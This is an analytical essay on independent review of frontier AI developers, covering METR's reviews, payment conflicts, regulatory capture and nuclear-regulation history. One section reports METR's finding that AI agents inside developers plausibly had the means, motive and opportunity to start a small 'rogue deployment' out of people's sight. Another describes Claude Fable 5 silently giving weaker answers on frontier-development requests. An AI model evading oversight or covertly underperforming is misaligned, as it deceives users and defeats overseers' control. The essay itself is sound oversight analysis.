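Developers use the term "external assessment" for several different kinds of work. OpenAI distinguishes between independent tests of a model's capabilities, reviews of the company's own methods, and sessions in which specialists try the model on real tasks from their field. In all three, OpenAI decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says its members use third-party assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the developer to judge when an assessment is appropriate.

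Anthropic has published rules for choosing the reviewers of its Risk Reports. Reviewers must be experts in testing for dangerous capabilities and have incentives to be candid. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people doing the review, nor anyone above them in the organisation, can have a financial interest in Anthropic. None of these people can be a relative, partner or housemate of anyone at the company. Anthropic consults its board about the choice and needs the approval of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, though the rules don't let the Trust pick a reviewer itself.

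The rule on income is looser. It warns against teams that "depend entirely" on Anthropic and its peers for their income and standing, so a firm earning 80% of its revenue from AI developers might still qualify.

Anthropic also largely controls when a review is compulsory. It must get one if a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model the company has concluded is past its threshold for automated research, or if the Trust asks for one. Anthropic based its November declaration on expected future models, so it is unclear whether it makes a review of the next report compulsory.

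In a compulsory review, Anthropic sends the reviewer the report within a week of submitting it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. It can remove only what the law or the protection of its legal rights requires. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have normally approved the report by then, so the reviewer comments on a decision they have already made. Anthropic hopes to move the review earlier.

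The amount of evidence reviewers see has varied a lot. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of its August 2026 report. The METR team that reviewed the section on automated research also had extensive private data.

The contract determines what the reviewer can publish. Anthropic could veto Jurkovic and colleagues' review or redact any part of it, but did neither. For the review of automated research, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the missing material mattered to the findings. Evaluators testing GPT-5 needed OpenAI's approval to publish work done before the release (Future of Life Institute, 2025), but they could publish freely about tests they ran independently on the released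 model.

In November, METR used its right to disclose redactions. In its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR reported that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and included a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could accelerate other developers. That is a legitimate reason, but it creates a particular problem for this threshold, because the best evidence that AI is speeding up research is also likely to help rivals speed up their own. The public may therefore never see that evidence.

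Anthropic doesn't promise to act on a reviewer's findings. It did prepare changes to its February Risk Report after METR criticised the report, and METR (2026) wrote a second review that took the expected changes into account. METR published both reviews and recommended the original, so readers could see what had been wrong with the report as first submitted. In an earlier pilot, METR and Anthropic had each revised their documents several times in response to the other. Such exchanges correct mistakes, but readers who see only the final versions can't tell how many were corrected.

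### One report on four companies

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that runs on its own without people's knowledge or permission. METR asked the same question about all four companies instead of reviewing a company's account of its own model.

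Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text a model produces while working through a problem. The companies also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI and how fast AI was progressing. METR ran its own tests and combined the results with public research and an exercise in which a tester embedded at a company probed its defences. It then wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the companies on which confidential facts it could use, and wrote the public report.

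METR considered whether the agents had the means to cause harm, whether they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards left them an opportunity. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand serious efforts to find and remove it. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

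This design has two advantages over reviewing a Risk Report. METR chose the question, so a company couldn't steer the review towards a threat it had already handled well. METR also examined models the companies were using internally, whether or not they planned to release them. The companies had no right to approve the industry-wide report, although they received a draft a week before publication.

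The companies kept considerable control in other ways. Until a company approved the use of its private information, it could leave without METR telling anyone, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and dropped out. Companies could also redact or anonymise facts about themselves, and METR mentioned this only if it thought the omission highly relevant to its conclusions.

METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships with the companies affected the report. It pushed back on redactions only when it thought the matter important enough, sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and there is no sign that it changed them to please anyone. But comparisons between companies would have been very useful to someone deciding which one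 to trust.

### What happens when the examined party pays

METR is funded mostly by donations and takes no money from AI companies. It also can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers, though it makes significant use of free access to the companies' models. Few organisations can fund themselves this way. If every developer needs regular reviews, many reviewers will be businesses, and the easiest arrangement is for the developer to hire one.

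Letting a developer choose its reviewers can produce bad reviews even if every reviewer is honest. Suppose each of three reviewers has an independent 30% chance of missing a serious flaw. A developer that must use one of them gets an undeserved pass 30% of the time. If it can consult all three and publish the most favourable report, it gets one about 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). Payment makes this worse, because reviewers who know the developer can hire someone else have a reason to become more lenient.

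The best-known example is credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks that turned mortgages into securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report found that in 2006, Moody's gave its top rating, triple-A, to 30 mortgage-related securities every working day, and that 83% of the mortgage securities it rated triple-A that year were later downgraded. The agencies had also badly misjudged the housing market, so payment wasn't the only cause of the poor ratings.

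*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, examines how payment affects ratings. From 1970 to 1974, Moody's charged bond issuers while Standard & Poor's still charged investors, and Moody's gave the same bonds higher ratings on average. The gap disappeared once Standard & Poor's also charged issuers, because its ratings rose.

### The Gujarat experiment

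The strongest evidence that a different arrangement can work comes from Gujarat, India. The state required many of its more polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their air and water pollution every year and report the results to the environmental regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test an alternative over two years, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly put 233 of 473 factories under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. For the first group:

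- the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random
- auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, so the factory had no control over their pay
- independent technical staff revisited a random sample of factories and repeated the auditors' measurements
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine matter in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. Their readings clustered suspiciously just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Auditors who worked under both systems were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from finding more honest people.

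The factories then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with factories under the old rules, a modest average effect. The largest reductions came from the worst polluters, which makes sense because the regulator could shut a factory down but tended to save such penalties for extreme cases. Better information changed the factories' behaviour because the regulator could act on it. Gujarat later adopted random assignment of auditors.

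The researchers introduced the changes together, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. The new fee was also higher than factories usually paid, which may have let auditors do more careful work.

Assessing AI models differs from auditing factory pollution in two ways. First, an engineer can check a pollution reading by measuring the chimney again, but two competent teams can disagree about whether a model would "significantly help" a novice. Second, Gujarat had hundreds of factories and a pool of qualified auditors. Only a handful of organisations can assess a frontier model, and random assignment doesn't achieve much if there are only two candidates.

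The central pool and the repeat checks would transfer more easily. A levy of 0.1% on Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 would have raised about $16 million for independent reviews. A second team could retest a sample of the first team's findings, much as the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Astra provided a check on OpenAI's rating.

### How current proposals compare

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed plan for AI audits, sets out four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they use more private information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at how it operates. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier developers and the second, as a near-term goal, for the leading ones. At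 the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

Several of their recommendations address the problems the Gujarat trial exposed. They want standard contracts, so that companies can't shop for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They call for urgent work on making auditors less dependent on payment from the companies they audit. They also want a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one the United States created after the Enron scandal to inspect accounting firms. The plan doesn't go as far as assigning auditors at random, but it would be a big improvement on letting each developer negotiate its own terms.

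Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A legal requirement prevents a developer from quietly withdrawing, as the companies in METR's pilot could. But Gujarat's old audits were also compulsory, and Illinois's audits won't be independent either if developers choose and pay the auditors. Annual audits are also infrequent for an industry in which METR's review of a February report was out of date by May.

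In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. The same month, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator with input from industry. In September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). However, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) relays a report that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg advised President Trump against the idea.

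*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that the companies first wanted federal oversight, but they now reportedly plan to run the standards body themselves. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reports that they hope to launch it around the end of the year, without government supervision. The body would turn their voluntary commitments into specific standards, set qualifications for auditors and write rules for reporting incidents. It might also test models itself.

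FINRA gets its money from the firms it oversees, so industry funding alone doesn't rule out effective regulation. But almost all brokers who deal with the public have to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules. The planned AI body would copy FINRA's industry funding and membership, but no government agency would oversee it. It could still help, because three companies applying one standard would find it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and each would want the others to comply. But all three would also benefit from a standard that was easy to meet. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that a FINRA-style regulator's design will determine whether it works.

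Placing evaluators inside the companies is the proposal that has advanced furthest. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR staff had begun working with access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings. Embedded evaluators can notice things that nobody thought to put in a report, such as a switched-off biological filter.

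Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic, but it sells services built on Claude and so has a commercial interest in Claude's reputation.

Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people for the job and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

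The point about social ties is fair, and Anthropic's rule covers only families, partners and housemates. But METR has twice publicly criticised how Anthropic judged its models, which is evidence against the idea that METR is too friendly to be useful. The evaluators' lack of authority is a more serious problem. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors have legal authority, while METR's staff can stay only as long as Anthropic lets them.

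Even legal authority doesn't fully protect embedded examiners from pressure. Carmen Segarra, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, said her superiors pressed her to soften a finding about how Goldman handled conflicts of interest, and then fired her in 2012. The New York Fed denied her allegations, and a court dismissed her lawsuit. Rotating evaluators every year or two would reduce the risk that they become too close to the people they watch, though each new team would need time to learn how the company works.

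In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that outside testers alone can't change companies' behaviour. Among other things, she wants a way to tell affected outsiders when a model fails a safety check, and a requirement that the company fix the problem. The Gujarat results support her view, since the factories that cut pollution the most had the most to fear from the regulator.

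### Auditing a weak standard

An audit's usefulness also depends on the standard it applies. Even a fully independent auditor, paid from a central pool and assigned at random, would have to certify that Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%, complied with xAI's 50% limit on lying. The certificate would be accurate, but many readers would wrongly take it to mean that the model was honest.

About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. The company specifies that this review concerns "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer could confirm that the right people approved a Risk Report on time without asking whether its conclusions were true. The external reviews of Risk Reports are more demanding, because reviewers also judge the reasoning and can disagree with the conclusion.

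In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that discussion of auditing has outpaced the science. Companies rarely make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could verify or refute, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an advanced model would try to undermine human control. Cotra wants the evidence to be more open so that researchers can develop standards worth auditing against. Brundage and colleagues reply in effect that much of this evidence must stay confidential, which is why auditors need to see it. An auditor with full access can tell the public whether the evidence supports a company's claim. But if the company claims only that it has met its own threshold, someone still has to decide whether that threshold was set at the right level.

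## Whether self-set thresholds favour incumbents

Competitor clauses let a developer relax its safeguards in response to its rivals' actions. Critics also accuse the leading developers of using safety rules to hold rivals back. They argue that a leading company writes a threshold it can accept, encourages lawmakers and customers to treat it as the standard, and gains an advantage because smaller companies find it much harder to meet.

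David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". A month later Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said people were promoting dubious studies "so that open source models are regulated out of existence". The economist Jason Furman, who advised President Obama, warned in 2024 that AI rules could protect incumbents from competition. Sacks had invested in start-ups and Meta had published the weights of its main models, and these interests are a reason to check the two men's argument carefully, though they don't refute it.

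### The economics of the charge

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often want regulation, because a government can keep out competitors in ways a company can't. If a rule raises prices slightly, each customer loses too little to fight it, while the companies that benefit gain enough to lobby for it. Stigler pointed out that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new major airline since its creation in 1938.

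Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a company can profit even from a rule that raises its own costs. If the rule raises rivals' costs more, they produce less or charge more, and the market price rises. The company gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule costs every developer $20 million a year for tests, audits and lawyers. A large developer with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on compliance, and a small one with $100 million spends 20%. If the small developer made a profit of $15 million a year before the rule, it now loses $5 million a year and eventually closes. Half of its sales, $50 million, then move to the large developer, which makes 50 cents of profit on each extra dollar. The large developer gains $25 million and pays $20 million for compliance, so its yearly profit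 is $5 million higher than before the rule.

This holds only because the cost is fixed. The cost of monitoring like OpenAI's grows with computing use, so a rule requiring such monitoring would cost large and small developers about the same share of their computing bills.

Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains why such rules can attract sincere support. Baptists wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers wanted the ban because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The two groups didn't have to cooperate. Self-interest often shows in the form a rule takes. In 1977, for example, Congress in effect required new coal-fired power stations to install scrubbers even if they burned clean coal, which gave environmentalists a pollution law and let producers of dirtier coal keep their customers.

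An AI company can contain both groups, with staff who fear a catastrophe and investors who would profit from the rules those staff recommend.

### From one company's practice to everyone's rule

A self-set threshold initially burdens only the company that wrote it. California's SB 53 doesn't tell developers where to set their thresholds, so a rival can set an easier one. The charge that self-set thresholds favour incumbents would be more serious if the standards body planned by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI wrote their practices into a standard that lawmakers or insurers then adopted. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), and 15 described companies influencing policy by setting its agenda. Publishing a framework is an effective way to set the agenda because lawmakers can copy it.

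Testing is the most obvious fixed cost, and it is modest for any developer that can train a frontier model. At an assumed $300 an hour, the 1,375 hours that testers spent attacking GPT-5.3-Codex would have cost about $410,000, while training a frontier model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Trials with novices cost more, and a small company may struggle to find qualified specialists at any price. Testing costs would matter most to universities and start-ups that adapt other companies' models, if a rule covered them.

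A company can also gain by proposing a rule that requires what it already does. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) notes that Amodei wants the federal government to impose his proposals on every frontier developer and touts Anthropic's voluntary adoption of some of them. Anthropic already has outside evaluators working inside the company, so a law requiring them would require little change from it, while a rival would have to start from scratch.

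There is an innocent explanation for companies recommending their own practices to regulators. METR originally planned for companies to try out safety practices before regulators adopted them, and a company will naturally recommend what it believes in. Amodei's recommended wait before using a new model to build better ones is also much longer than Anthropic's own.

### Why open-weight developers have the most to lose

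Most of the safeguards in the leading frameworks work only if the developer controls access to the model. Anthropic can filter requests, ban an account, or fix a weakness after someone finds a jailbreak. An open-weight developer gives up these options when it publishes the weights. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but users can easily remove that training. Security against theft is pointless for a file that anyone can download. A rule requiring such safeguards above a threshold would therefore ban the open release of any model above that threshold, even if the rule didn't mention open weights.

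Releasing a model's weights may carry more risk than offering access through the company's servers. Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm by multiplying a model's contribution by an exposure factor, which is 1 when the public uses the model through the company's servers. Open weights can raise the factor above 1, because people can copy the model, retrain it, remove its protections and build it into automated tools. Suppose a model would add $600 million a year in expected harm through the company's servers, and open release doubles the exposure. Under a $1 billion limit, the company could sell access but could not publish the weights, because publishing them would add $1.2 billion. The doubling is invented, and Anterola and colleagues' own factors are assumptions, so nobody yet knows how large the difference should be.

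Open-weight developers have some alternatives. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from a model's training data. The model resisted up to 10,000 steps of later training on such text, though it could still use dangerous information that a user supplied. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it retrained the model to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, and concluded that even this version fell short of its "High" capability threshold.

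Developers can publish open weights under a threshold-based framework as long as their models stay below the threshold, but fewer of the best models will stay below it as models improve.

Thresholds also leave out the benefits of open weights, such as independent research and customers who don't depend on a few suppliers. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, argues in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a technology this powerful won't remain under one private company's control, and that an open ecosystem is safer than companies and governments fighting over it. His argument doesn't address the risk of biological weapons, where one irreversible release could be enough. But a company that sells access to closed models has no commercial reason to point out what its thresholds omit.

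### The Claude Fable 5 safeguards

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first of its Mythos-class models that the general public could use. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that if the model received a request about hacking, dangerous biology or copying its abilities into another model, it handed the request to the weaker Opus 4.8 and told the user.

Anthropic disclosed another safeguard only in the model's 319-page system card. When someone asked for help with frontier model development, such as building the systems used to train large models, Fable 5 would answer less effectively without the user knowing. Anthropic could do this by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or making small changes to its weights. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a post by an AI safety researcher, quotes the passage in full. Anthropic estimated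 that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Anthropic said it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without similar protections. It added that its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and that a technical barrier would stop those most willing to break the rules.

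Goldman (2026) collected objections to the policy in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast.ai, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Lambert called the safeguard one of several "quietly rolled-out market entrenchment tactics".

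Anthropic apologised the day after the launch and said it would no longer apply the restriction silently. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that flagged requests would now visibly go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic kept the restriction, citing its terms of service and the need to preserve America's lead in chips and software. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop these refusals entirely.

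One argument for silence was security, since attackers often find jailbreaks by trying thousands of prompts and keeping those that get past the filter, and a model that only does slightly worse gives them little to learn from. But *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) asks why Anthropic didn't then do the same to hackers and people seeking biological weapons, where the danger is more immediate. Silence also kept users from reporting mistakes and kept safety researchers, whose work often resembles frontier development, from knowing whether they were affected.

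The restriction was also a poor match for the danger Anthropic described. It made no exception for developers with strong safeguards. OpenAI and Google could use their own models instead, so it presumably burdened academics, start-ups and open-model developers more, and they were further from building anything comparable.

Howard proposed that the company with the best model agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else could. This would slow progress at the frontier and spread power more widely, but it would also help more companies reach the frontier, including careless ones. Anthropic's fear was reasonable, but it acted on that fear in a way that restricted its potential competitors and left its own research unrestricted.

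If declaring a threshold crossed leads to restrictions on potential competitors, the cost to the company, C, can be negative, and the company gains from acting no matter how small the danger is. In June, Anthropic considered its models' ability to speed up AI research serious enough to restrict outsiders, but it did not declare that it had met its own threshold for automated research until November. These positions are compatible, since a model can be worrying before it reaches a threshold, but both suited the company.

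Futurism noted that Anthropic published its report on AI building itself only days before the launch. This is some evidence of sincerity, although the company had filed confidentially for its share offering just over a week earlier.

### Small-company exemptions and big-company lobbying

Existing laws exempt small developers from most of the burden. SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The small developer in the example above would not have to publish a framework. A company just over the revenue limit would pay 4% of its revenue. That is 40 times the large developer's share, but it is much less likely to put the company out of business. A bank or an insurer could still expect a small supplier to meet the same standard as Anthropic.

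Large developers can still have a motive to burden their large rivals. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports a dispute over a Massachusetts proposal that would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months. Anthropic already pays much of this cost, so the proposal might well burden its main competitors more. But the split is evidence against the idea that the largest companies are working together to impose strict rules.

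Incumbents have often tried to weaken rules. In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most capable models, but a month later *TIME* reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required safety precautions for the most expensive models, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

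凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) carries a Chinese translation of Amodei's reply to critics, dated December. Amodei recalls that the big companies disliked SB 1047 far more than ordinary legislation. He spent weeks on possible amendments and read public choice economics, which studies self-interest in politics, to see whether the charge of regulatory capture was valid. He concluded that capture happens in some industries but that critics' application of the idea to AI makes almost no sense.

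The companies' opposition to SB 1047 is good evidence that they did not expect strict rules to help them, but it doesn't rule out Stigler's theory, which also covers an industry that gets weak rules. By Amodei's own account, SB 53 passed only after its author made compromises so that at least one large AI company besides Anthropic would support it or stay neutral. If the largest companies can decide how strong a law is, they have considerable influence over it, even if they don't use that influence against start-ups.

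### The leaked Anthropic bill

On 16 October 2026, *Politico* published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) adds that no other agency could suspend a model's development, release or internal use.

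Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress. He credits it with good provisions on company security, containment failures and automated research. The likely winners and losers differ by provision:

| Provision | Who would gain? | Who would lose? |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce must prove an imminent catastrophic risk in court | All frontier developers | The public, if a dangerous model stays in use during the case |
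| No other agency may suspend a model | All frontier developers, Anthropic especially | Agencies with their own concerns |
| Evaluators certify themselves, and developers may pay them | Developers wanting a cheap audit, and lenient evaluators | Rigorous evaluators, and people relying on the audits |
| Federal law overrides state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports | Large developers, which those rules mainly cover | States that want stricter rules |
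| Commerce can't set standards for evaluators or safe models | All frontier developers | The public, if the risks outgrow the law |
| Security, containment and automated research rules | The public, and developers with strong protections | Developers with weaker protections |

Only the last row fits the theory of raising rivals' costs. Cheap audits would make it easier for small companies to comply. Most of the draft would instead have protected the whole industry, including OpenAI and Google, from the government.

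Anthropic had a reason to want that protection. Lawfare describes how the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. Hashim quotes Mowshowitz's view that "Anthropic is more afraid that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic" than that it will be unable to enforce them against everyone. That fear explains the draft better than a plot against start-ups does.

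The court procedure is the most revealing provision. Amodei argues that an agency with unlimited power to block models may become careless and approve too much, while one that must justify its decisions in court will be more rigorous. As Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out, the draft told the court to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it available. Amodei's argument is a reasonable case for judicial review, but it doesn't explain this omission.

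The draft also fits poorly with Anthropic's public position. *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reports that in June the company told Congress not to override state rules without a "rigorous" federal law. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the draft as a partial translation of the company's published proposals and noted that its damage and casualty thresholds came from California law. He agreed to revise the section on state laws. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that the draft fell far short of the strong standard that would justify overriding the states. He added that the government should be able to block first and argue later, because mistakes with frontier AI can be irreversible.

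Amodei later accepted responsibility for the errors, said the override was too broad, and admitted he had not read the text. That makes a deliberate scheme on his part less likely. But the draft could have become self-serving without anyone planning it, if staff unknowingly resolved each uncertain point in their employer's favour, as some auditors do for their clients.

### Telling self-interest from concern

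If a rule would both reduce risk and help a company, the company's support for it is weak evidence of its motives. It helps to look at what its leaders believed before they had much to gain. Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed, so he did not invent his concern about AI safety to protect Anthropic's market share. But this doesn't show that each of Anthropic's current proposals is the best way to reduce risk.

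Rules that burden Anthropic more than its rivals provide better evidence. A longer wait before using new models for research might be one such rule, because Anthropic relies heavily on AI to build AI. However, a wait that binds every developer could preserve the leader's advantage, so how much it burdened Anthropic would depend on whether the company was ahead at the time.

Another test is whether a company choosing between rules that reduce risk equally picks the one that hurts competitors least. Anthropic could let developers with strong safeguards use its best models for AI research, and let an outsider check which requests it blocks. It could also support funding tests through a levy on revenue, which would remove the advantage fixed costs give large companies. A company concerned only with safety would have little reason to object to any of these measures.

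Outsiders could compare what a company says publicly with what it asks for in private. Amodei says the two have always matched at Anthropic. Anthropic could let people check this by publishing its proposed legislative text when it sends it to lawmakers.

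## Separating promotion from regulation: lessons from nuclear power and offshore oil

Governments have several times asked one agency to promote a dangerous industry and keep it safe. Critics blamed this double role for failures in American nuclear power, American offshore oil and Japanese nuclear power, and in each case the government eventually split or replaced the agency. A frontier developer has the same two roles when it decides whether its own model is safe to sell, so these cases offer some evidence of what separating the roles could do for AI.

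### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear technology to private companies. It gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) three roles: making nuclear weapons, encouraging a civilian nuclear industry, and protecting the public from its hazards. These roles were "in many respects inseparable and incompatible", according to a history published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the AEC's safety work.

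The conflict affected what the AEC studied and published. Its licensing staff relied on the division that developed new reactors for safety research. The head of that division, Milton Shaw, thought the safety problems of existing designs were largely solved and preferred to spend the money on a new type of reactor. In the mid-1960s, the AEC had experts update its 1957 study of a worst-case accident. The new estimates were far worse, partly because reactors had become larger, and the AEC withheld them until 1973.

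The biggest dispute was over emergency cooling. Reactor fuel stays hot after a shutdown, so if a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to flood the core before the fuel melts. In small-scale tests in 1970 and 1971, most of the emergency water failed to reach the core. The AEC, which promoted nuclear power as well as regulating it, responded in June 1971 with interim criteria. These included a safety threshold of 2,300°F for the temperature of the metal tubes that hold the fuel, and companies had to show by calculation that their reactors would stay below it.

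On 30 November 1971, the AEC opened a rulemaking to consider how to refine the criteria, according to the D.C. Circuit (1975), a federal appeals court. Hearings ran from January 1972 to July 1973. Opponents led by the Union of Concerned Scientists cross-examined the AEC's witnesses, and the hearings revealed that several of the agency's own experts doubted the calculations. In December 1973 the AEC lowered the limit to 2,200°F and tightened the rules for the calculations. Critics still found the criteria too lax, but the AEC had made its own threshold stricter while it was still both promoting and regulating nuclear power, probably largely because of the public hearings.

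The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 split the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), though no accident had triggered the change. The hearings and several lawsuits had damaged trust in the AEC, while President Nixon and the industry wanted faster licensing after the 1973 oil embargo, so a separate regulator appealed to both sides. The Senate Committee on Government Operations intended its bill to consolidate the government's scattered energy research and upgrade nuclear regulation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation in January 1975, and research and promotion went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

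Four years later, on 28 March 1979, the worst accident in American commercial nuclear power happened under the new regulator, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. President Carter appointed a commission, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, which found that some of the AEC's promotional attitude still influenced the NRC, which had inherited much of the AEC's staff.

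The Kemeny commission also found that the NRC often lacked first-hand information and had to rely on the industry's records. In September 1977, a valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, as one later did at Three Mile Island. The Ohio operators had also cut back the emergency cooling, but the reactor was running at low power and they recovered in time. An engineer at the company that supplied both reactors warned colleagues in writing that it could happen again, but the company didn't pass the warning to its customers. The NRC knew about the Ohio incident but didn't recognise its importance.

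### The Minerals Management Service

The US Minerals Management Service (MMS) began as an attempt to collect more oil and gas royalties. Christopher Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time* recounts that the agency previously responsible for them was losing the government hundreds of millions of dollars a year. In 1982 Interior Secretary James Watt moved royalty collection to the new MMS, which also leased the seabed to oil companies and inspected their rigs. Congress wanted "expeditious and orderly development" of offshore oil, but it also wanted the Interior Department to protect workers and the environment.

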